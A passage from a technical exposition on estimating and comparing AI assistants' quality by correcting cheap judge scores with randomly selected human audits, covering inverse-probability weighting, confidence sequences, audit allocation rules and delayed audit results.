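
Out of 1,000 outputs from each candidate, reviewers see about 500 with high scores and 50 with low scores. Candidate 1's plain average is about $(500 \times 0.75 + 50 \times 0.25)/550 = 0.70$, and Candidate 2's is about $(500 \times 0.25 + 50 \times 1)/550 = 0.32$. Candidate 2 is better but looks far worse, even though reviewers check 55% of all outputs. The ranking stays reversed until $p$ reaches two thirds, when reviewers would be checking 83% of outputs.

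A narrower interval would make matters worse, because it would shrink around the wrong value and lead the company to stop early and confidently choose the worse candidate.

### The corrected score

Let $A$ be 1 if the coin calls for an audit and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

$$H = F + \frac{A}{\pi}(Y - F).$$

$H$ is the cheap score, plus the residual multiplied by $1/\pi$ if the answer was audited. The residual gets this weight because an audited answer that had a 5% chance of an audit stands in for twenty answers like it. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

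A single corrected score can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. If an answer with a cheap score of 0.9 and an audit probability of 0.05 turns out to be a failure, its corrected score is $0.9 - 20 \times 0.9 = -17.1$. If it turns out to be a success, the corrected score is 2.9. With an audit floor $p$, corrected scores can lie anywhere from $1 - 1/p$ to $1/p$, so the company's floor of 0.05 gives a range of −19 to 20. Only the average of the corrected scores is meaningful, and small audit probabilities make that average noisy.

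The proof that the average is right has two steps. Let $G$ be the full record just before the coin toss: all earlier evaluations, the chosen candidate, the case, the score $F$ and the probability $\pi$.

*Step 1: average over the coin.* Given $G$ and the outcome $Y$, only $A$ is still random, and it equals 1 with probability $\pi$. So $A/\pi$ has mean 1, and

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid G, Y] = F + (Y - F) = Y.$$

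*Step 2: average over the case.* Given the earlier record and the choice of candidate $k$, the case is a fresh draw from the population. The average of $Y$ over that draw is the audited mean by definition, so

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{earlier record}, k] = \theta_k.$$

The differences $H - \theta_k$ thus have mean zero given the past, and their running sum is a martingale with bounded increments. The proof for a single stream applies to this sum, with a range of $2/p - 1$ instead of 1.

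In the reversed-ranking example, Candidate 1 has no residuals, so its corrected scores equal its cheap scores and average 0.5. Among Candidate 2's low-scoring outputs, nine in ten keep their cheap scores, which average 0.25, and the remaining tenth get corrected scores that average $0.25 + 10 \times 0.75 = 7.75$. The group's average is therefore 1, its true value. Candidate 2's high-scoring outputs average 0.25, and its overall mean is 0.625.

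The average of the first $n$ corrected scores is unbiased for any $n$ fixed in advance, but not necessarily at a stopping time that depends on the data. For example, suppose scores are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and an evaluator stops after the first score if it is 1 and after the second otherwise. The reported average equals 1 in half of cases and has mean 0.25 in the other half, so its expected value is 0.625 instead of 0.5. The confidence sequence keeps its coverage despite this bias.

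### What each condition does

The proof rests on four conditions, and the company can violate any of them without noticing.

**The coin ignores the unseen outcome.** Step 1 needs the chance of an audit to be $\pi$ for successes and failures alike. Suppose a judge gives every answer 0.5, half the answers succeed, and the recorded probability is always 0.10. Reviewers hear about complaints, however, and pull those cases, so that failures really have a 15% chance of an audit and successes a 5% chance. The average corrected score then tends to

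$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{0.05}{0.10} \cdot 0.5 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{0.15}{0.10} \cdot 0.5 = 0.25,$$

half the true value. Counting audits would not expose the problem, since the overall rate is still exactly 10%. The company may use a complaint that arrives before the toss, but it has to do so by raising $\pi$ and recording the new value.

**The recorded probability is the real one.** Suppose the review queue is often full, and staff drop half of the requested audits at random without recording it. The real probabilities are then half the recorded ones, so the average includes only half of each assistant's mean residual. The estimates become $0.58 + 0.06 = 0.64$ for Assistant 1 and $0.80 - 0.075 = 0.725$ for Assistant 2, so the company picks the wrong one again. In the March version of their paper, Ao and colleagues advise managers to log the audit probability with every evaluation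 and track changes to the audit policy, so that the probabilities can be reconstructed later.

**The audit probability never falls below $p$.** Answers with no chance of an audit always keep the judge's scores, so the judge's errors on them are never corrected. If the company never audited the top-scoring fifth of an assistant's answers, and the judge overrated those by 0.3, the estimate would be 0.06 too high, which is more than the gap between Assistants 1 and 2. This can happen even when the overall audit rate is high, so the March version recommends a minimum rate within every segment, such as each language or customer tier.

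The corrected scores are unbiased as long as every audit probability is positive. The interval also needs the fixed floor, because if the probabilities could approach zero, no single range would contain all the corrected scores and Hoeffding's lemma would give no usable bound.

**Cases are fresh draws.** This condition matters only in step 2. If the company sent Assistant 3 only easy questions, each corrected score would still average to the outcome of its answer, but the estimate would describe Assistant 3 only on easy questions. A change in the mix of customers halfway through the run would change the mean itself, as a model update does.

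### Replacing the cheap score with a better prediction

Nothing in step 1 depends on $F$ being the judge's score. Any prediction $m$ between 0 and 1 will do, provided it is fixed before the coin toss:

$$H = m + \frac{A}{\pi}(Y - m), \qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid G, m, Y] = m + (Y - m) = Y.$$

This is the augmented score. The company can fit $m$ to the audits returned so far, for instance by setting $m = a + bF$, clipping it to $[0, 1]$, and updating $a$ and $b$ after each returned audit. A bad fit does not bias the average, because the audits correct the prediction's errors.

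The prediction for each answer must be fixed before its audit result is known. If the company refitted its prediction after each audit and used the new fit for the answer it had just audited, a flexible enough model would reproduce that outcome exactly, making the residual zero. Audited answers would then contribute $Y$, and unaudited ones would contribute $m$ without correction. With a 10% audit rate, predictions that average 0.80 and a true mean of 0.65, the estimate would tend to $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.785$.

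A better prediction reduces noise. Given $G$ and $Y$, the augmented score has mean $Y$ and variance $(Y-m)^2(1-\pi)/\pi$, so its total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\pi} - 1\right)(Y - m)^2\right].$$

The first term would remain even if reviewers checked every output. Selective auditing adds the second term, which depends on the squared residuals.

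In the simulation of the four assistants, the judge scores Assistant 2's answers 0.7 or 0.9, but they succeed with probability 0.65 in either case. Using the judge's score as the prediction gives an expected squared residual of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5 and 0.23 for always predicting 0.65. The score does worse than these constants because it is too high on average and carries no information about which answers succeed. Fitting the prediction would bring $b$ close to zero.

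### Spending a fixed audit rate

The company can afford to audit a fraction $\rho$ of answers on average, and it wants to know which answers should get a higher probability. Write $g$ for the expected squared residual given the case and the score. According to the variance formula, the best rule for estimating one audited mean minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g}{\pi}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\pi] = \rho, \quad p \le \pi \le 1.$$

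Raising $\pi$ slightly for one type of answer lowers $g/\pi$ at the rate $g/\pi^2$. If this rate were higher for one type than for another, the company could gain by moving audits from the second to the first. At the optimum the rates are therefore equal. Calling their common value $\lambda$ gives $\pi = \sqrt{g/\lambda}$. Where this falls below $p$ or above 1, the nearest permitted value is best, because $g/\pi + \lambda\pi$ is convex in $\pi$. The full rule is

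$$\pi^\star = \mathrm{clip}\left(\sqrt{g/\lambda},\; p,\; 1\right),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the average rate $\rho$. Jerzy Neyman found the square-root principle for stratified surveys in 1934.

Ao and colleagues illustrate the rule with two equally common segments, one noisy with $g = 0.25$ and one quiet with $g = 0.05$. The audit probabilities should have the ratio $\sqrt{0.25/0.05} \approx 2.24$. At an average rate of 10%, different ways of splitting the audits compare as follows:

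| Rule | Noisy segment | Quiet segment | $\mathbb{E}[g/\pi]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Proportional to $g$ | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.50 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt g$ | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.31 |
| The company's 15% and 5% | 15% | 5% | 1.33 |
| The same two rates swapped | 5% | 15% | 2.67 |

Auditing in proportion to $g$ varies the audit rate so much that it is no more precise than a uniform rate, and here it would also break the company's 5% floor. The square-root rule is as precise as a uniform 11.5% rate. The company's rough rule is close to optimal if low-scoring answers are noisier, but much worse than no targeting if high-scoring answers are noisier.

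The gains are larger when the judge's errors are concentrated. If all of them fall on an identifiable 5.3% of answers, auditing all of those answers and 5% of the rest keeps the overall audit rate at 10% and reduces $\mathbb{E}[g/\pi]$ to a tenth of its value under uniform auditing. In general, the improvement can approach a factor of $1/\rho$. The March proof of this let $g$ grow without limit in one segment, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The November version fixes the proof by letting $g$ shrink towards zero in the other segment.

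The March paper calls the values 0.25 and 0.05 residual variances, but its derivation uses expected squared residuals. These differ when the judge has a consistent bias. If the judge overrated every answer in a segment by exactly 0.3, the residual variance would be zero, while the expected squared residual would be 0.09. That segment still needs audits, because the estimate includes a correction of $-0.3/\pi$ when an answer is randomly selected for audit and no correction otherwise. The two quantities are equal when a fitted prediction removes the bias.

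The company does not know $g$ in advance. It can sort answers into bins by case type and score, average the squared residuals of past audits in each bin, and rescale the probabilities to keep to the target rate. Early estimates will be poor, which reduces precision but does not bias the corrected scores, because $\pi$ still depends only on information from before the toss.

### Why the best rule for one mean may not find the winner

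The clipped rule makes the estimate of one audited mean as precise as possible. But the company wants to know which mean is largest, and an audit that helps with one of these goals can be nearly useless for the other.

For example, suppose two candidates answer the same question, one human label scores both answers, and the judge overrates both by 0.3 on billing questions. Both candidates have large squared residuals on these questions, so the clipped rule sends many of them to reviewers, even though the error cancels in the comparison. When one label scores both answers, Ao and colleagues replace $g$ with the expected squared difference between the two residuals, which is zero for these billing questions.

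Even that rule improves only the estimate of a difference, and the most efficient way to identify the winner can conflict with it. The same paper gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, 0 and 1. Candidate 1 succeeds 70% of the time and Candidate 2 succeeds 20% of the time, on both kinds. The judge scores Candidate 2 as 1 on kind 0 and 0 on kind 1, so the expected squared residual for Candidate 2 is 0.8 on kind 0 and 0.2 on kind 1. The clipped rule therefore favours kind 0.

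To declare Candidate 1 the winner, the evaluation has to rule out two alternative worlds in which Candidate 2 is better. The evidence from one audit of Candidate 2, measured as the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true world, is:

| | Success rates of Candidate 2 on kinds 0 and 1 | Evidence from an audit on kind 0 | Evidence from an audit on kind 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | 0.96 and 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
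| Second alternative | 0.59 and 0.93 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

Audits on kind 0 quickly rule out the first alternative but provide little evidence about the second. Ruling out the second requires audits on kind 1, and more of them, because each provides less evidence. When an audit costs ten times as much as an evaluation, the cheapest policy audits every case of kind 1 and six in seven of kind 0. It costs 4.2% less than the best constant rate. No policy that audits at least as often where the squared residual is larger can cost less than that constant rate.

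A saving of 4.2% is small, and the calculation assumes that the true world is one of three known possibilities. A replay with real human preferences gave a larger difference. Ao and colleagues used 2,039 judgments comparing the answers of six language models, and stopped once they could certify that a model was within 0.05 of the best. Allocating judgments by estimated residual variation took 1,527 labels on average. A rule that chose the judgment expected to most narrow an unresolved comparison took 1,087, and the same rule without judge scores took 1,133. In this dataset, targeting unresolved comparisons reduced the number of labels far more than using judge scores did.

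### Audits with other aims

Many companies already have a review process, often to catch errors before they do harm. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) design such a process in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* for a stream of AI decisions, each with a confidence score. An audit reveals whether a decision was wrong and corrects it if so. They aim to audit as little as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape review near a target $\alpha$.

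Their simplest method audits every decision whose confidence is below a moving threshold $\tau$, and spot-checks the others with a small probability $\gamma$. After each round it updates the threshold by

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(1 - \pi - \alpha)\,\frac{eA}{\pi},$$

where $e$ is 1 if the decision was wrong and $\eta$ is a step size. Take $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. An error found below the threshold lowers $\tau$ by $0.1\eta$, since the process is catching errors there. An error found by a spot check raises it by $17\eta$, because that error stands in for about nineteen others that nobody caught. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of missed errors differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of errors. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 1,000 errors, that is 0.04.

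Unlike the corrected score, this guarantee does not require fresh draws, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the decisions. But it does not rank candidates, because two assistants can have the same share of their errors escape review, say a tenth, even if one makes 100 errors and the other makes 500.

Catching errors and estimating the audited mean also call for different audits. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.05 to answers that succeed 5% of the time. Nearly all of them are failures, so a process for catching errors should review every one. But auditing them adds little to the estimate of the audited mean, because the score already matches their success rate and $g$ is only 0.05. The clipped rule would audit them less than half as often as answers with a score of 0.5 that succeed half the time. Still, the threshold method audits answers at random, with a recorded probability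 of at least $\gamma$ and a coin flip that doesn't depend on the outcome. If the cases are fresh draws, a company can therefore compute valid corrected scores from its logs.

Financial auditors face a problem closer to estimation. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know what fraction of the total value of a company's fixed list of transactions is misstated. At each step the auditor draws one unaudited record $i$ with a chosen probability $q_i$. If the record holds a share $v_i$ of the total value, and a fraction $f_i$ of that share is misstated, the auditor computes $f_i v_i/q_i$. This is inverse-probability weighting again. For a record with 1% of the value and a 2% chance of selection, the result is half the record's misstated fraction.

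No record is drawn twice, so the draws are not independent. The expected value of $f_i v_i/q_i$ is the misstatement remaining in the unaudited records, which changes after every draw. Shekhar and colleagues account for this by subtracting the misstatement already found from each possible value of the total. They test each value with a separate betting game and keep those for which the gambler's wealth has stayed below a set threshold. By Ville's inequality, the sets of values they keep form a confidence sequence.

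They use AI predictions in ways that parallel the choices above. If the predictions of $f_i$ are accurate, the auditor can draw records in proportion to value times predicted misstatement. This is a form of the square-root rule, since $f_i$ is fixed and the square root of $f_i^2$ is $f_i$. If the accuracy is unknown, the predictions serve as a baseline that the method learns to ignore when they are uninformative.

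Sampling without replacement suits a comparison on a fixed test set, because uncertainty about the set's average disappears once reviewers have checked every item. An interval for a whole population of questions would still have some width at that point. But the company is choosing an assistant for future customers, and auditing all of last month's questions would measure only how the assistants did that month.

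## The variance process: worst-case and observed spread

The corrected scores average to the audited mean, and the boundaries for a single stream apply to them. The interval's width depends mostly on $V$, the running total of the variance bounds. The easiest valid choice of $V$ gives a nearly useless interval at realistic sample sizes. Computing $V$ from the scores can make the interval more than ten times narrower.

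### A clock set by the worst case

Ao and colleagues run two sequences for each candidate, one for its mean cheap score and one for its mean residual, and add their half-widths. Cheap scores lie between 0 and 1, so their clock is $V = N/4$, as before. The weighted residual

$$Z = \frac{A}{\pi}(Y - F)$$

lies between $-1/p$ and $1/p$, a range of $2/p$. Hoeffding's lemma then adds $(2/p)^2/4 = 1/p^2$ to the clock for every evaluation, so $V = N/p^2$.

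Suppose the company audits every answer with probability 0.1, so that the floor is also $p = 0.1$, and runs each of its four assistants 10,000 times. A total error of 0.05 split over eight sequences leaves 0.00625 for each. The clock for the cheap scores stands at 2,500, in the block that ends at 4,096, and the clock for the residuals stands at 1,000,000, in the block that ends at 1,048,576. The doubling-block boundary gives

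$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sqrt{2\cdot 4{,}096\cdot\log\frac{2}{0.00625\,w_{12}}} \approx 0.03, \qquad \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sqrt{2\cdot 1{,}048{,}576\cdot\log\frac{2}{0.00625\,w_{20}}} \approx 0.51.$$

The total half-width is 0.54. If the estimate for Assistant 2 is 0.65, its interval runs from 0.11 to 1, so after 10,000 judge calls and about 1,000 human reviews the company has ruled out only values below 0.11. With the company's usual floor of 0.05, the residual half-width alone would be 1.03, and the interval would include every value from 0 to 1.

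Bounding the whole corrected score as one variable helps only slightly. Its range is $2/p - 1 = 19$ instead of 20, and the company needs four sequences instead of eight, each with an error of 0.0125. The half-width is then 0.49. The main benefit is that the company can replace the cheap score with a prediction it keeps refitting.

The worst-case clock also does not depend on how many audits the company buys. If the company kept the floor at 0.1 but raised the real audit rate to 20%, it would pay for 1,000 more reviews per assistant and the half-width would not change. Ao and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the floor because it gives a valid interval for every audit policy that never goes below it.

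### How much of the assumed spread is real

The weighted residual $Z$ is zero whenever there is no audit, which is nine times in ten. Its expected square is $\mathbb{E}[g/\pi]$, where $g$ is again the expected squared residual given the case and the score. Even if the judge were wrong by a full point on every answer, the expected square would be $1/p = 10$. A variance of $1/p^2 = 100$ would be correct if $Z$ were $-10$ half the time and $+10$ the other half.

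Most judges do better than that. A judge that is completely wrong on one answer in twenty and exactly right on the rest has a mean squared residual of 0.05. The expected square of $Z$ is then $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, and the variance of $Z$ is at most 0.5, since it is the expected square minus the squared mean residual. The worst-case $V$ therefore grows at least 200 times too fast. A factor of 10 comes from ignoring that audits are rare, and a factor of 20 from ignoring that the judge is usually right. Because the half-width grows with the square root of $V$, it is about 14 times too large.

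The company can't set $V = 0.5N$ in the same boundary. It doesn't know the true variance, and this choice of $V$ would violate the sub-Gaussian condition because $Z$ occasionally takes large values, which need a different proof. If half of this judge's errors are too high and half too low, $Z$ equals $+10$ once in 400 evaluations and $-10$ equally often. At $\lambda = 1$, the left-hand side of the condition, $\mathbb{E}[e^{Z}]$, is then about 56, while the right-hand side is $e^{0.25} \approx 1.3$.

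### Building the clock from observed squares

Such a proof replaces the assumed variance with the squares of the scores the company has seen. The version here, which Ao and colleagues use in a simulated review queue, is called an empirical-Bernstein sequence. It is named after Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance and the range.

Let $H_i$ be the corrected score of evaluation $i$. It lies between $1 - 1/p$ and $1/p$, so its distance from the midpoint $c = 1/2$ is at most $B = 1/p - 1/2$. Before evaluation $i$, the company fixes a positive weight $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i B < 1$. Define $\phi(u) = -\log(1-u) - u$.

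*Step 1: a bound on the logarithm.* For $|x| \le u < 1$,

$$\log(1 + x) \ge x - \phi(u)\frac{x^2}{u^2}.$$

To see this, write $x - \log(1+x) = x^2\int_0^1 \frac{t}{1+tx}\,dt$. The integral decreases as $x$ increases, so its largest value over the allowed range is $\phi(u)/u^2$, at $x = -u$.

*Step 2: insert the score.* Set $x = \lambda_i(H_i - c)$ and $u = \lambda_i B$, and exponentiate:

$$\exp\{\lambda_i(H_i - c) - q_i\} \le 1 + \lambda_i(H_i - c), \qquad q_i = \phi(\lambda_i B)\frac{(H_i - c)^2}{B^2}.$$

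*Step 3: average.* Given the earlier record, $H_i$ has mean $\theta$. The right-hand side therefore has mean $1 + \lambda_i(\theta - c)$, which is at most $e^{\lambda_i(\theta - c)}$. Dividing by this exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\{\lambda_i(H_i - \theta) - q_i\} \mid \text{earlier record}\right] \le 1.$$

The running product of these exponentials is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. The same steps with $x = -\lambda_i(H_i - c)$ give another one for errors in the opposite direction. By Ville's inequality and a union bound over both directions and all $K$ candidates, with total error $\delta$,

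$$\left|\frac{\sum_{i\le N}\lambda_i H_i}{\sum_{i\le N}\lambda_i} - \theta\right| < \frac{\log(2K/\delta) + \sum_{i\le N} q_i}{\sum_{i\le N}\lambda_i} \quad \text{for all } N \text{ and all candidates.}$$

With a constant weight, this is the earlier straight-line boundary on a new time scale. For small $u$, $\phi(u)$ is close to $u^2/2$, so the sum of the $q_i$ is close to $\lambda^2 V_N/2$, where $V_N = \sum (H_i - c)^2$. The company can compute $V_N$ from its own records.

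Step 3 works only if the company fixes each weight before it draws the case, not merely before the audit result arrives. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 40%, giving double weight to the high-scoring answers would make the average tend to $(2 \times 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.67$ instead of 0.60.

### The half-width in the running example

Write $L = \log(2K/\delta)$ and let $s^2$ be the average of the observed squares $(H_i - c)^2$. Using $\phi(u) \approx u^2/2 + u^3/3$ and the weight $\lambda = \sqrt{2L/(Ns^2)}$, the half-width is approximately

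$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 L}{N}} + \frac{2BL}{3N}.$$

The average square has two parts, one from the outcomes and one from the audits:

$$s^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \tfrac12)^2\right] + \left(\tfrac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-F)^2\right] = 0.25 + 9 \times 0.05 = 0.70$$

for outcomes of 0 or 1 and uniform auditing at $p = 0.1$. With $L = \log 160 \approx 5.08$ and $B = 9.5$, the half-width at $N = 10{,}000$ is $0.027 + 0.003 = 0.030$, compared with 0.49 from the worst-case clock.

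That weight is best for $N = 10{,}000$. A constant weight would keep the interval from shrinking to zero, so Ao and colleagues use weights that decline slowly, $\lambda_i = 0.04/\sqrt{1 + (i-1)/10{,}000}$. The last column below uses their weights and the same judge.

| Evaluations per assistant | Cheap score, worst case | Residual, worst case | Sum of the two | Whole corrected score, worst case | Observed squares |
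|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.011 |

The worst-case interval after 100,000 evaluations is still wider than the observed-squares interval after 1,000. Raising the audit rate to 20% while keeping the floor at 0.1 now helps too, lowering $s^2$ to 0.45 and the best half-width at 10,000 evaluations to 0.025.

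The term $2BL/(3N)$, which is of order $1/(pN)$, is there because the observed squares can be misleadingly small. The judge in this example makes a serious error on one answer in twenty, and one answer in ten is audited, so audits expose about one serious error per 200 evaluations. There is a 37% chance that the first 200 evaluations expose none, in which case the observed squares would look the same as a perfect judge's. The interval stays valid because $\lambda_i B$ must be below 1, which keeps the half-width above $BL/N$ whatever the data. Here that bound is $48/N$, or 0.24 after 200 evaluations.

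The four assistants are harder to measure than this example, because the judge's scores do not help predict which of their answers succeed. Their mean squared residuals are between 0.23 and 0.29. Assistant 2's is 0.26, which gives an $s^2$ of 2.59 and a best half-width of 0.055 after 10,000 evaluations. That half-width is larger than the five-point gap between Assistants 1 and 2, but the interval is still useful, unlike the worst-case one.

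### Choosing the weights as the data arrive

The best weight depends on $s^2$, which the company doesn't know when it starts. The weights used in the table suit an $s^2$ of about 0.70. For Assistant 2, they give a half-width of 0.071, which is 30% wider than the 0.055 that the best weights would give. The interval keeps its coverage because any weights fixed in advance are valid.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set each weight from the scores that came before it. This is called predictable tuning. For scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and error $\alpha$ for one candidate, they recommend

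$$\lambda_i = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}\; i\,\log(1+i)}},\; \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}$ is the variance estimated from the first $i-1$ scores. The estimate starts at 1/4, the largest variance possible on this scale, so the early weights are cautious. They also measure the squares from the running mean of the earlier scores instead of a fixed midpoint. That matters when the true mean is far from the midpoint, though for these assistants it changes little.

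The factor $i\log(1+i)$ makes the weights decline at a rate that keeps the interval shrinking at all sample sizes, roughly like $\sqrt{\log N/N}$. At 10,000 evaluations, this default gives a half-width of about 0.036 for the judge with a mean squared residual of 0.05 and about 0.068 for Assistant 2. These half-widths are 20% to 25% wider than those from the best constant weight chosen with knowledge of both the variance and the final sample size.

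A company that cares mainly about one sample size $n$ can put $n$ in place of $i\log(1+i)$. For independent draws, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the half-width at $n$ then approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\alpha)/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. Bernstein's inequality gives the same leading term but requires knowing $\sigma$. An earlier empirical interval by Maurer and Pontil has $\log(4/\alpha)$ in place of $\log(2/\alpha)$.

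Howard and colleagues had already built a confidence sequence from observed squares by averaging over many bet sizes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their own sequence performs similarly. It can be computed with a formula, while the earlier one requires solving an equation at every evaluation, and in their experience the formula is over 500 times faster.

### Betting on each possible mean

Step 1 replaced a logarithm with a lower bound, which wastes some of the gambler's wealth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this loss with a separate betting game for every possible mean $m$, the approach that Shekhar and colleagues apply to financial audits. In the game for $m$, the gambler's wealth after $N$ rescaled scores $X_i$ is

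$$\prod_{i\le N}\left(1 + \lambda_i(m)\,(X_i - m)\right).$$

If $m$ is the true mean, each factor has expected value 1. The confidence set contains every $m$ for which the wealth has stayed below $1/\alpha$. Bets must lie between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ so that wealth never becomes negative.

Ramdas, in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, a conference tutorial, gives a simple rule for the size of the bets:

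$$\lambda_i(m) = \frac{\hat\mu - m}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - m)^2},$$

with the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ estimated from earlier scores. It approximates the bet that makes wealth grow fastest. The gambler bets nothing against a value that agrees with the data so far, and bets more when the scores are less noisy.

In the simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting sets were narrower than the empirical-Bernstein ones, partly because they also adapt to skewed data. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that the Hoeffding, Bernstein and predictably tuned empirical-Bernstein intervals are all special cases of betting. Betting sets take more computation because they have no closed formula, so the company has to check a grid of values for $m$ or search for the two endpoints. With some betting rules, the values that are not rejected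 may not form a single interval.

A recent application suggests how many audits the tighter methods can save. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audit a fixed set of 33,403 species labels from Kenya. They predict the corrected labels, weight each audited error by the inverse of its selection probability, and use the results to build a betting confidence sequence. To find the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, their method needed a median of 603 audits over 100 runs, while an older confidence sequence needed 4,021. Betting accounts for only part of the difference, because they also audit more labels from groups predicted to be uncertain. On all four datasets tested, this targeting lowered the median number of audits compared with random selection under the same betting sequence.

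### Doing without a known floor

Using observed squares reduces the floor's effect on the interval's width but does not remove it, because $B$ is still about $1/p$. Suppose the company audits 99% of answers at a rate of 1 in 5 and the remaining 1% at 1 in 1,000. If the mean squared residual is 0.05 in both groups, the weighted residual has an expected square of only 0.75. But the floor is 0.001, so $B$ is about 1,000, and the half-width after 10,000 evaluations is at least 0.51.

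These two rates come from a medical example in Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022). *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* uses data from a system that picks an action for each case, such as a treatment, with recorded probabilities, to estimate how well a different rule would have done. The standard method weights each result by the different rule's probability of the chosen action divided by the recorded probability. Selective auditing is the special case in which the actions are "audit" and "don't audit" and the different rule audits everything, so the weight is $A/\pi$.

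*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), by Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, introduced a sequence for this problem that needs no limit on the weights. In audit terms, it drops the proxy score and uses $AY/\pi$, which has mean $\theta$ and is never negative. To find a lower limit for $\theta$, the gambler bets only that the scores will average more than $m$. Scores can't fall below zero, so any bet below $1/m$ keeps the gambler's wealth positive. This holds however small $\pi$ is, because a small $\pi$ only makes the positive scores larger, which increases the gambler's wealth. For the upper limit, the same argument applies to failures, $A(1-Y)/\pi$, whose mean is $1-\theta$.

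If the company uses $AY/\pi$ instead of the corrected score, it loses the reduction in variance that the judge's score provides. With 10% auditing and an audited mean of 0.65, $AY/\pi$ has a variance of 6.1, compared with 0.68 for the corrected score when the mean squared residual is 0.05. Dropping the judge's score would therefore put the lower limit about three times as far from the estimate.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues put a prediction back in but limit its size. For audits, their lower limit uses the augmented score from the previous section with the prediction

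$$m = \min(F,\, k\pi),$$

where $k$ is a number the company chooses in advance or from earlier data. This score is never below $-k$, so any bet below $1/(m' + k)$ is safe when testing a mean of $m'$. Setting $k = 0$ gives back $AY/\pi$. At a 10% audit rate, $k = 1$ cuts every cheap score above 0.1 down to 0.1, and a cheap score of 0.8 counts in full only if $k$ is at least 8. In their simulations, a larger $k$ made the interval narrower in long runs but wider at the start, because it forces the early bets to be smaller.

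These methods require the recorded probabilities to be correct and positive, and the outcomes to lie between 0 and 1. The 2021 sequence also assumes a fixed selection rule, while Waudby-Smith and colleagues let the rule change with the data, as the company's audit rule may. They also have a version for drifting means, which covers the average of the means so far and so remains meaningful after a vendor updates a model. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a narrow interval. Karampatziakis and colleagues reported tight intervals in experiments but had no theory of their width. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a closed-form interval whose width shrinks like $\sqrt{\log\log N/N}$ for independent draws, provided the weighted outcomes have a finite variance.

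*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses this formula to find the best of several policies, a task similar to choosing among assistants. Its variance process is the sum of the squared differences between each rescaled score and the mean of the earlier ones, or 1 if that sum is smaller.

A company that controls its own audit rule may not need to use its final, smallest floor on the audit probability from the start. The empirical-Bernstein proof also works if $B$ changes from one evaluation to the next, as long as the company knows, before drawing each case, the smallest probability its rule could assign. Lin and colleagues rely on the same fact when they recompute the possible range of the score before every audit. The company could then begin with a high floor and lower it as it learns where the judge is reliable.

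## Audit outcomes that have not yet come back

The proofs so far assume that a reviewer returns each outcome before the next evaluation starts. In practice, some audits are always pending, and the company can't compute an answer's corrected score until its outcome arrives. The proofs no longer hold if the company instead applies the same method to outcomes in the order they come back.

### Why the order of return misleads

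Suppose the company submits one answer from Assistant 1 at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reviewers check every answer, so the cheap scores are not used. The assistant succeeds 70% of the time. A success comes back after 1 unit of time and a failure after 5.

By time 10, the successes among the first nine answers have returned, an average of $9 \times 0.7 = 6.3$. Failures have returned only from the first five answers, an average of $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. Successes therefore make up $6.3/7.8$, or about 81%, of the expected returns.

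The earlier proofs require each new score to have mean $\theta$ given everything in the record. Outcomes taken in the order they return don't meet this condition. No failure can come back before time 6, so every earlier return must be a success. Later, anyone watching the queue can tell that an answer has failed if its outcome has been pending for more than one time unit.

In this example the distortion fades because only a few audit outcomes are pending at any time. By time 100, the share of successes among expected returns is 71%. But the distortion can still reverse a comparison between assistants that started at different times. If the company adds Assistant 2, whose true success rate is 65%, its share after 10 units is about 77%, so it would look better than Assistant 1 does after 100 units.

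If the company treats pending audits as if it had never requested them, the estimate includes only part of the mean residual, even when the delays are unrelated to the outcome. The same happens when staff drop audits from a full queue.

### The requested record and the returned record

Delay creates two filtrations, the requested record and the returned record. The requested record contains everything about every evaluation so far, including audit outcomes that nobody at the company has seen. The returned record marks an audit as pending until its outcome comes back, and only then includes the outcome.

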